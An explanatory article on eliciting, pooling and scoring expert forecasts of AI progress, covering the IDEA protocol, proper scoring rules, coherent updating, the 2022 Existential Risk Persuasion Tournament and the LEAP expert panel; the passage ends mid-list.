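# Expert forecasts of AI progress under short deadlines and changing evidence

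## How expert probabilities are elicited, pooled and scored

Structured expert elicitation collects experts' probability estimates by a fixed, documented procedure and combines them by a stated rule. Ecologists, nuclear engineers and volcanologists use it when a decision can't wait for data. Since about 2022, several research groups have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). They ask panels how high the best model will score on some test next year, when machines will be able to do most jobs, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

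Experts who answer the same survey about AI progress may rely on different evidence, because new results can come out while the survey is open. Researchers usually show the panel the current value of the quantity being forecast (the baseline) and then leave the survey open for a few weeks (the survey window). Suppose the baseline is a best score of 40% on a mathematics test, the question asks for the best score at the end of the year, and on day ten a company releases a model that scores 55%. An expert who answered on day three gave a reasonable forecast that is now out of date. An expert who answers on day twenty may not have heard of the release, or may be waiting for someone independent to check the score. What the organisers can conclude from these forecasts depends on whether experts could revise them, how the organisers combined them and how they will score them.

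### The steps of an elicitation

An elicitation starts with a question that somebody can later settle. "Will AI be good at mathematics by 2027?" is no use. "What is the highest score on this test that its maintainers will have published by 31 December 2027?" is better, though even careful questions go wrong. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people for 14 estimates about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. They never managed to score the question on stranded turtles, because the agency's methods of collecting and reporting the data changed while the survey was running. Two other questions turned out to be ambiguous. (A benchmark whose maintainers correct its problems halfway through a survey raises the same difficulty as the turtles.)

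Next the organisers choose experts. Credentials were a weak guide in the reef study, where neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own knowledge had any important correlation with accuracy. Randomly formed groups of five to nine people did about as well as all 58 who finished. One study with 13 scorable questions hardly settles who should sit on a panel about AI, but it is evidence against relying on one famous expert.

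Survey designers also have to decide whether to show experts a baseline, such as today's record. An expert who misremembers the record will give a poor forecast, but experts who all start from the same number may stay too close to it. Because of this second risk, Hemming and colleagues included past data only where it was already public and the question was unclear without it. Surveys of AI experts, including the monthly LEAP panel, tend to show current figures.

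Participants then give private estimates before they see anyone else's. In the reef study, each person had two weeks to state a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. People chose different confidence levels, so the organisers rescaled every interval to 80% confidence. For example, if a participant gave a best estimate of 50, a lower bound of 35 and a confidence of 60%, the adjusted lower bound would be 50 − 15 × (80/60) = 30. Participants could correct any adjusted figure that misrepresented their beliefs.

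Each group then saw its members' answers without names, discussed them by email for ten days, and had a few more days to revise. When revising, one participant changed a starfish density from 60 to 0.6. The exercise took five weeks from the opening teleconference to the final deadline.

Revision mostly helped. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate, and the typical group's 80% intervals contained the true value 77% of the time, up from 69%. It is much less clear that the groups' best estimates improved, because those that changed moved closer to the truth only about half the time. As Hemming and colleagues point out, the study also had no control group that revised without feedback, so a second look alone might have helped as much.

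The last step is pooling, which turns many estimates into one.

### Delphi, IDEA and the classical model

In a Delphi study the organisers collect anonymous estimates, send everyone a summary of the group's answers, and ask again, for two or more rounds. Participants have little or no direct contact, which keeps a senior or talkative member from dominating. Organisers usually hope the answers will converge, but convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, since people can move towards the middle of the group simply because it is the middle. Researchers have run Delphi studies on AI with panels of people and, more recently, of language models.

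The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is the modified Delphi that the reef study used. Participants investigate a question and answer it alone, discuss the spread of answers, and then estimate again in private. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and bring out evidence, and participants need not agree at the end. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* also relies on this feature, and applied the protocol to the question of which social-science findings would replicate.

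Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on test questions. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers a set of "seed" questions from the same field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each seed quantity, an expert typically states a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile, which are the values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of not exceeding. If the quantiles are right, about one of every twenty true values should fall below the lowest quantile, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest. The analyst calculates how probable a mismatch at least as large as the observed one would be if the expert's quantiles were right. The expert's weight is based on that probability multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges were. Experts for whom the probability is below a cut-off get no weight.

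The cut-off can exclude many experts. Across 33 professional studies of this type, 227 of 320 experts had a probability below 5%, the conventional threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

The model is awkward to apply to AI because there are few good seed questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, counts the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Questions that resolve within months can fill part of the gap, but it is unknown whether skill at those carries over to questions about 2040.

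### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen, and their 80% intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

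The Brier score measures calibration and usefulness together. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 90% gives a worse one, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If the 70% belief is accurate, the 90% report will still score better seven times out of ten, so forecasters should not be judged on a single question.

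Many AI questions ask for a quantity, and the usual scoring rule for these is the quantile loss, or pinball loss. If a forecaster gives the value q for the quantile at level τ and the outcome is y, the loss is τ × (y − q) when y is above q and (1 − τ) × (q − y) when y is below q. For example, if an expert's 75% quantile for next year's best test score is 60, a score of 70 gives a loss of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and a score of 50 gives a loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

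This asymmetry makes the rule proper. For a 75% quantile, raising the forecast by one point reduces the loss by 0.75 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.25 if the outcome is lower. The expected changes cancel out when the outcome has a 75% chance of being lower than the forecast, which is what a 75% quantile means. At the median (τ = 0.5), the loss is half the distance between forecast and outcome.

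### Pooling several forecasts into one

Suppose three experts put the chance of some event at 10%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 30% and the median is 20%. If the third expert had said 99%, the median would still be 20%, but the mean would rise to 43%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The three experts' odds are 1/9, 1/4 and 3/2. Their product is 1/24, the cube root of that is about 0.347, and converting back to a probability gives 0.347/1.347, or about 26%.

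Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right rule for pooling probabilities depends on how the reports relate to one another, and they derive the conditions for two sources. The mean of the probabilities is correct when one of several alternative pictures applies and nobody knows which; an equally weighted mean also requires each picture to be equally likely. The geometric mean of odds is correct when the sources repeat the same evidence. If each source instead has its own independent evidence and all started from the same prior, their odds should be multiplied, with a correction if that prior was not 50%.

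Applying the same multiplication to the three experts above, with a 50% prior, gives odds of 1/24, or a probability of 4%. So the same three answers support anything from 4% to 30%, depending on an assumption about the experts that we can't check from their answers.

Multiplying would be a mistake for most AI panels because the members read the same announcements and benchmark tables, so the same news would be counted once per reader. A compromise is to "extremize" the pool, which scales the average log odds by a factor somewhat above 1 and moves the result away from 50%. A factor of 1.5 would turn the 26% pooled forecast into 17%. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. The right factor for a new panel is unknown until some of its questions have resolved.

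Pooling well-calibrated forecasts can produce a poorly calibrated one. For example, two fair coins are tossed, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that both landed heads. Ann sees only the first coin and Ben only the second. Each says 50% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails, so each is perfectly calibrated. Averaging their forecasts gives 50% when both coins land heads and 25% when only one does. The event therefore always happens when the average is 50% and never happens when it is 25%. The average is miscalibrated because Ann and Ben each have half of the relevant information, and averaging their probabilities doesn't combine what they know.

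Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that mixing two different calibrated probability distributions always gives an uncalibrated one, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) starts from this result. Averaging the forecasters' quantiles instead of their distributions doesn't solve the problem. In a worked example with three forecasters, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an expected squared error of about 2.8 for the combined forecast. The combined forecast's variance was about 4.2 when the distributions were averaged and 3.5 when the quantiles were, so both methods overstated the uncertainty.

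Averaging experts' probability distributions produces a wider distribution, which helps because experts tend to be overconfident. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports theoretical and empirical support for this, but also that the average can still be overconfident if the experts are overconfident and all think alike.

### When an estimate should change

To update coherently, a forecaster should expect their later estimate to equal their current one on average. In symbols, E[p(later) | what I know now] = p(now). If the estimates they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each is, average 40%, their estimate today should be 40%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

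In the two-coin example, the probability of two heads is 25% before any toss. After the first toss, it will be either 50% or 0%, with equal chances. The estimate is therefore certain to change, but the average of its possible new values is 25%, the same as before the toss.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the rule into a test that can be applied without knowing the right estimate. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). For a coherent forecaster who eventually learns the answer, expected movement equals initial uncertainty. With the coins, initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the estimate goes from 25% to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. If it lands tails, the estimate drops to 0% and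 stays there, for a movement of 1/16. Heads and tails are equally likely, so expected movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. Over many questions, much more movement than this suggests that people are overreacting or forgetting what they knew before, while much less suggests that they are underreacting to evidence.

A forecaster who raises an estimate five times in a row may be reacting too slowly to evidence, or may be forecasting well. The pattern looks bad because it suggests the forecaster could have made the whole change at once. But the rule for good forecasting requires only that the current estimate equal the probability-weighted average of possible future estimates. It doesn't determine how those estimates are spread around the average.

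On a question with a deadline, a forecaster's estimate can fall several times in a row without any of the updates being wrong. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in each month in which it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it happens within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If it hasn't happened after one month, the chance that it happens by the deadline falls to 69%. After two months without the event it is 65%, and after six it is 47%. At the outset, a coherent forecaster knows there is a 90% chance that next month's estimate will be about three points lower and a 10% chance that it will jump to 100%, which average out to 72%. The chance of six falls in a row is about 53%.

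The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people who think a catastrophe from AI is unlikely should generally expect to grow less worried as evidence comes in, so steadily growing more worried is a warning sign. He makes an exception for a small risk that depends on something likely that hasn't happened yet. In an invented example, there is an 80% chance that somebody builds a certain kind of system and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, so the risk today is 4%. The forecaster can say in advance that the risk will probably rise to 5%, when the system is built.

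The rule limits how far such drift can plausibly go. Carlsmith notes that someone whose probability is now 1% should give less than a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and less than a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%.

A single series of estimates is therefore weak evidence about whether a forecaster updates coherently. Augenblick and Rabin show that one series of very small movements can never be enough to reject coherent updating. When the forecasts are expected values, such as an expected year of arrival, no series can reject it unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was.

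*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* tracks the dates named individuals gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point at which machines can do most mental work better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 and 2024, most of those who changed their dates moved them earlier. During 2025 most moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. These people were watching the same few model releases, so a dozen revisions in one direction may be separate responses to the same news rather than herding. Telling whether forecasters update too slowly or were just unlucky takes many resolved questions and the dates of every revision.

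### Anchoring, stale forecasts and the time horizon

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to a number the forecaster saw or produced earlier, such as the baseline in the question or the forecaster's own first answer. Hemming and colleagues thought that their participants "strongly anchor on their initial estimates", since the typical person changed only three of thirteen best estimates after ten days of discussion. Small revisions don't prove anchoring, because the discussion may have contained little that was new. A researcher would have to vary the anchor or the evidence at random to distinguish anchoring from a lack of new evidence.

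A forecast is stale when newer evidence has overtaken the information it rests on, however good it was when made. *We need Git for AI Timelines* gives an example from spring 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes quarterly forecasts, moved his date for an AI that can take over coding work from late 2029 to mid-2028. Five days later, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that arguably undercut some of the inputs to the revised date.

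Stale forecasts are easiest to spot when the quantity can rise but never fall, such as the best score so far. In the mathematics test at the start of this section, once a model has scored 55% (and the score stands), an early respondent's median of 50% for the end of the year is already too low, and pooling it with later answers pulls the result towards a value that is no longer possible.

Many recent forecasts concern the time horizon, a measure that the research group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to show how the model's chance of success changes as tasks get longer. In METR's *Task-Completion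 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A question about a model's "time horizon" has little meaning unless it specifies the success rate, because the estimate depends heavily on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%.

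The horizon also grows fast enough that a baseline can go out of date during a survey. The 2025 paper put its doubling time at about seven months since 2019, perhaps shorter since 2024. At a seven-month doubling time, smooth progress would raise the horizon by about 12% in five weeks, but progress is uneven. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which was only two months older. An expert who answered a survey in January would have seen half the figure that a colleague saw in March.

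Yet METR's confidence interval for those 12 hours ran from 5 to 66, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving too few difficult ones to set a firm upper limit. METR has since warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that the horizon greatly overstates the length of messy real work that models can handle. A panel member who learns halfway through a survey that the horizon has doubled must therefore judge both how much the models have improved and how far to trust the measurement. Doubts about the measurement may make a small revision reasonable.

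## Four months of deliberation in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, even though they had four months, teammates to argue with and money at stake. This makes the tournament a useful comparison for panels with short deadlines, whose underestimates might be due to haste. An expert with a full-time job and two weeks to answer may just add a little to today's best score.

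### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological threats, and 89 superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* instead reports 89 experts and 80 superforecasters.

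The tournament's main aim was to estimate the chance of human extinction and other global catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also forecast things that researchers could check much sooner, such as AI test scores. The institute counts 172 questions, while Matt Clancy counts 59 in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The institute's count is probably higher because it counted each date in a question separately.

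Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words, or about 30,000 each. Karger, who read the debates as they happened, thought some were excellent, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

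The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasion. They set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to be calculated with a proper scoring rule, and gave cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Because participants could not wait until 2100 for a bonus, on the long-run questions they also predicted what superforecasters and experts would answer, and could earn money for getting that right. An experiment with 1,500 members of the public gave Karger's team some evidence that this works. On short-run questions, people paid for matching superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for matching the truth, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

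Participants had a lot to get through in four months. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random subset of the 45 shorter-run questions, and some answered all of them. Karger estimated the time commitment at about 50 hours. Someone who spread that time evenly over all 59 questions would have had roughly 50 minutes for each, including the time spent reading and writing arguments.

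The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, and the definition of an AI-caused catastrophe alone ran to three pages. From the team stages onwards, participants could anchor on other people's forecasts. The institute's published summary of the accuracy results doesn't list the starting scores for the AI tests, so readers can't use it to measure how far participants' forecasts moved from those scores.

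A side survey of the public suggests that showing people reference probabilities can greatly change their forecasts. Several hundred people first gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers then showed them eight or ten known probabilities of rare events, and the same people's median answer fell to one in 30 million. When the organisers ran a version without the lowest reference probability, several respondents chose the new lowest number. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. As of September 2024, the team had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, so it was unclear whether their forecasts would have moved as much.

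### The AI forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported how the forecasts had done. Four of the resolved questions concerned AI performance on tests and competitions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
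| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the three tests, each probability is most naturally read as the chance a group gave to AI systems scoring at least as high as they actually did. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the Olympiad, the annual mathematics competition for the world's best school students. Across the four outcomes, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave 24.6%.

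These forecasts look terrible at first. If the four outcomes were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, the chance of all four happening would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. With the experts' probabilities, it would be about 1 in 500.

But the outcomes weren't independent. A handful of companies built the leading systems, all of which relied on large language models, and a training method that helps a model with MATH problems will probably help it with Olympiad problems too. In the extreme case, if one breakthrough could produce all four outcomes, the chance of getting all four could be as high as the probability of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. So for superforecasters, the chance of these results might have been 1 in 32,000 or 1 in 43, depending on how closely the outcomes were linked.

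Even the 1-in-43 figure should be interpreted cautiously, because for the three tests we chose which score to ask about after seeing the result. A calibrated forecaster's results should land in the top fifth of their predicted range one time in five. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY means that the score was close to the middle of what they expected, which is hardly an error.

Because the four outcomes largely share a cause, they are much weaker evidence about calibration than four independent outcomes would be. They are still good evidence that both groups, and superforecasters in particular, underestimated what language models would do between 2022 and 2025. To learn whether events that superforecasters call 7% likely generally happen more often than that, the institute would need many such forecasts on unrelated subjects.

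The panel's forecasts of spending on AI training were also too low. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the panel's median forecasts for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 as $35 million (superforecasters) and $60 million (experts). The research group Epoch AI estimated that developers had already reached $60 million in 2023. The panel and Epoch disagreed more about growth. The panel's forecasts implied that spending would grow by 6–11% a year (superforecasters) or 6–20% (experts), while Epoch's default range was 34–91%. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% a year, and less than two and a half at 34%. Developers get better test scores partly by spending more on training, so this error adds less evidence than an unrelated one would.

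Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't have a general habit of underestimating technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

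The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on AI, hydrogen and carbon capture, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about the other two. Knowing more about AI may well have helped their AI forecasts, but a group that was simply more optimistic about technology would have produced the same pattern.

### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

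Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules. A no-change rule forecasts that things will stay as they are, and a trend rule extends the recent trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

A hypothetical example shows why a no-change rule tends to score well on unlikely events. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who says 3% gets a Brier score of 0.0009, and a rule that always says 0% gets a perfect 0. The rule therefore scores better 97% of the time. Over many such questions the forecaster should average slightly better, at 0.0291 against 0.03, but a few dozen questions over three years may include none of the rare events.

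Forecasters expected AI scores to rise, and the scores rose even more than they expected, so the no-change rule would have missed by more than the forecasters did. The rule's overall success must have come from other questions, and it isn't a reason to assume that AI scores will stay the same.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the gap between the middle of a group and someone who beats 84% of it. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Taking a median cancels errors in different directions but does much less to correct an error that most people share, and on the AI tests both groups tended to err in the same direction.

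The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy might show whose views on extinction to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had predicted an unclear result a year earlier. He and his colleagues had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their median forecasts differed much. If both groups expect the same things to happen by 2025, events up to then can't show which group is right about 2100.

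The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Whether more time would have helped

The tournament is evidence that a few months to think and someone to argue with are not enough to make people forecast AI progress well. It is much weaker evidence about whether the extra time improved their forecasts, because the organisers had no comparison group with a short deadline. They also could not track how people revised their short-run forecasts, because there were so many questions that too few participants gave both an early and a late forecast on the same one. Karger called this a flaw of the project. Participants' first forecasts for MATH could have been either even lower than their final ones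 or more accurate.

We know more about revisions on the extinction questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Still, the AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion might explain the experts' drop, but so might the news at the time. Many more experts than superforecasters also left the tournament early, which makes comparisons of early and late answers less reliable.

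The biggest confound is the long gap between forecast and outcome. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Olympiad result came almost three years later. During that time, AI companies built several generations of models and developed new ways to train them. With another month of discussion in the autumn of 2022, participants could have made better use of the evidence that existed then, but they couldn't have had evidence from 2024. A panel that forecasts only six months ahead might therefore gain more or less from extra time than these participants did.

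The choice of AI researchers may also have affected the answers about MATH. The organisers chose those who seemed to qualify as experts from about 500 applicants, all willing to spend four months on the project. Karger thought the chosen experts were perhaps younger than most people's idea of an expert, and that more of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk.

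A contest with yearly deadlines offers some evidence that knowledge and feedback matter more than time spent forecasting. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests, including MATH and MMLU, as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025, and described the contest in Bounded Regret's *AI forecasting two years in*. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low at first. By the second year, Sarma and colleagues report, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters were still underestimating progress. The contest shared two tests with the tournament, so its results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

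Forecasters have also overestimated progress on MATH. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, a set of questions on a public forecasting site, users' median forecast for one date was 76.3%. The actual score was 69.6%, just below their 25th percentile. The best score before 2025 was 94.8%, according to the answer to Barnett's (2021) question on the same site. Because scores rose unevenly, forecasters could be too optimistic about one date and too pessimistic about a later one. They also overestimated the 2025 score on a coding test. The median forecast in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* was 88%, and the actual score was 81%.

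Karger concluded that he should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure. For a later study of nuclear risk, his team surveyed about 100 experts instead of holding four months of online discussion, with the option of sending another survey later.

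## Baselines and deadlines in a monthly survey of AI experts

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has sent its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a short survey about once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. Panel members work alone, and the institute left out debate because it had generally failed to settle disagreements in the 2022 tournament. Everyone receives the same five or six forecasting questions and has to answer all or nearly all of them, so each question gets far more answers than it would have in the tournament.

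*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues), which the institute published in November 2025 as Working Paper 5, describes the panel's design and first three surveys. For each question, respondents see background information, the rules for settling the answer and, where one exists, a historical baseline. They can change their answers for a short time after a survey comes out, and the organisers analyse only the final version.

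### The panel and its rewards

A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The organisers sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models and staff of well-known think tanks. LEAP is therefore a good guide to what prominent experts think, but their forecasts may not be accurate. In the reef study, credentials were a weak guide to accuracy.

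Of the about 4,000 experts on the organisers' lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. Invited experts could also recommend colleagues, which brought in others. Participation was lowest in industry, where 57 out of 1,640 took part. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the original invitees but only 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents.

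The organisers correct for this with a standard polling method called raking. They adjust the weight of each person's answers, one characteristic at a time, until the weighted panel resembles the original list of invitees in age, experience, education and several other respects. They also give each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. Weighting left the headline results essentially unchanged, so the surplus of effective altruists probably didn't drive them. But weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits such as how busy people are, and the experts too busy to take a survey may also be the ones who work with the newest models every day.

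Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 each. Superforecasters earn half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The fee is the same however long a survey takes, so any incentive to think harder has to come from prizes for accuracy. To award these, the organisers score probabilities with the Brier score, quantiles with the quantile loss and single estimates with the squared error, all of which are proper scoring rules. Joining late reduces a participant's chance of a prize in proportion to the questions missed, but answering a question never reduces it.

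How the institute turns scores into prizes also matters because, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, a scoring rule may stop rewarding honesty when large prizes go only to the top performers. Someone trying to finish first among 339 people can gain by making a bold forecast that will probably be wrong, because a sensible forecast close to everyone else's will almost never win.

Panel members also write down their reasons, and human and AI judges award prizes for the best ones. The organisers keep the judging criteria secret so that people can't write to please the judges.

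The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, but by only 4% between the second and third. A change in the panel's median from one year to the next could therefore partly reflect which experts stayed. Comparing each remaining expert's new answer with their old one avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth survey was the first to repeat a question from the opening one.

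### How long the experts took

The organisers tell experts that a survey should take 30 to 40 minutes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, or about eight minutes per question. The tournament's estimated workload, split evenly, was around 50 minutes per question.

Eight minutes is little time for what the questions require. One question in the first survey asked for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems, by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Respondents had to give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for each date, nine numbers in all. They also had to read the background and explain their reasoning. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words.

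Some respondents spent longer than the survey software recorded, so the 44 minutes is probably a lower bound. The software counts only time on the survey page and pauses when a respondent leaves, even to look something up. An expert who spent an hour studying test results and then ten minutes entering forecasts would be recorded as having spent ten minutes.

The 44 minutes experts spent is also weak evidence about time pressure, which depends on whether they wanted more time than they had. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on the same surveys for half the pay, so a longer session was evidently possible. Experts may have stopped at 44 minutes because they had other work, because the organisers had led them to expect a survey of about that length, or because they had nothing to add. To measure the effect of a deadline, the institute could give a random half of the panel two days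 to answer and the other half three weeks.

Superforecasters took twice as long as experts and gave similar forecasts, though they expected slightly less progress overall. This is only weak evidence that more time makes little difference, because the groups also differ in their knowledge of AI and experience of forecasting. Experts given another 45 minutes might have used the time quite differently from superforecasters.

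The organisers analyse only final answers, so the published results don't show how people responded to news while a survey was open. An expert who revised a forecast after a company released a new model looks the same in the results as one who first answered after the release. A forecast made before the release and never updated counts as much as theirs.

Several panel members skipped questions because they had inside information. This is fair in a contest with prizes, but it means a forecast may leave out people who could improve it, such as someone who has seen an unreleased model's test results.

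The skipped questions also made it harder to identify careless respondents, because people who skip questions finish quickly. The organisers therefore excluded people only if they both averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation. They removed two experts and 35 members of the public.

### What the baselines did to the forecasts

The table gives the baselines that respondents saw for six questions, along with the median expert's forecast for 2030.

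| Quantity | Baseline shown | Median expert forecast for 2030 | Forecast ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% | 20% | 74 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2.0% | 18% | 9 |
| Share of US electricity used for AI | 1.0% | 7% | 7 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 19% | 75% | 3.9 |
| Share of US adults using AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 2.5 |
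| Global private investment in AI | $130 billion | $260 billion | 2 |

Experts were clearly willing to move a long way from a baseline, at least when it was close to zero, but that doesn't rule out anchoring. Without the 0.27% baseline, they might have forecast 10% or 40% for self-driving cars, and no group answered without it.

On some questions, respondents also saw other people's forecasts. The page on electricity included a projection that all US data centres would use 4.6–9.1% of the country's electricity in 2030, and Epoch AI's estimate that AI alone could reach about 10%. The experts' median of 7% is within the first range and below Epoch AI's estimate. They may have relied on these projections or reached a similar number from the same evidence.

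The question about work hours shows how much a wrong baseline could matter. Respondents forecast the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, as estimated by a survey-based study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis or a similar one. The organisers gave a baseline of 2.0%, from an early version of the St. Louis study. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the organisers now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Respondents saw the 2.0% baseline when forecasting, and their median forecast for 2030 was 18%.

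What the experts would have said if they had seen 4.1% depends on how they reached 18%:

- If they thought in multiples, they expected the share to grow by a factor of 18/2 = 9. Starting from 4.1%, that gives 9 × 4.1 = 36.9%, or about 37%.
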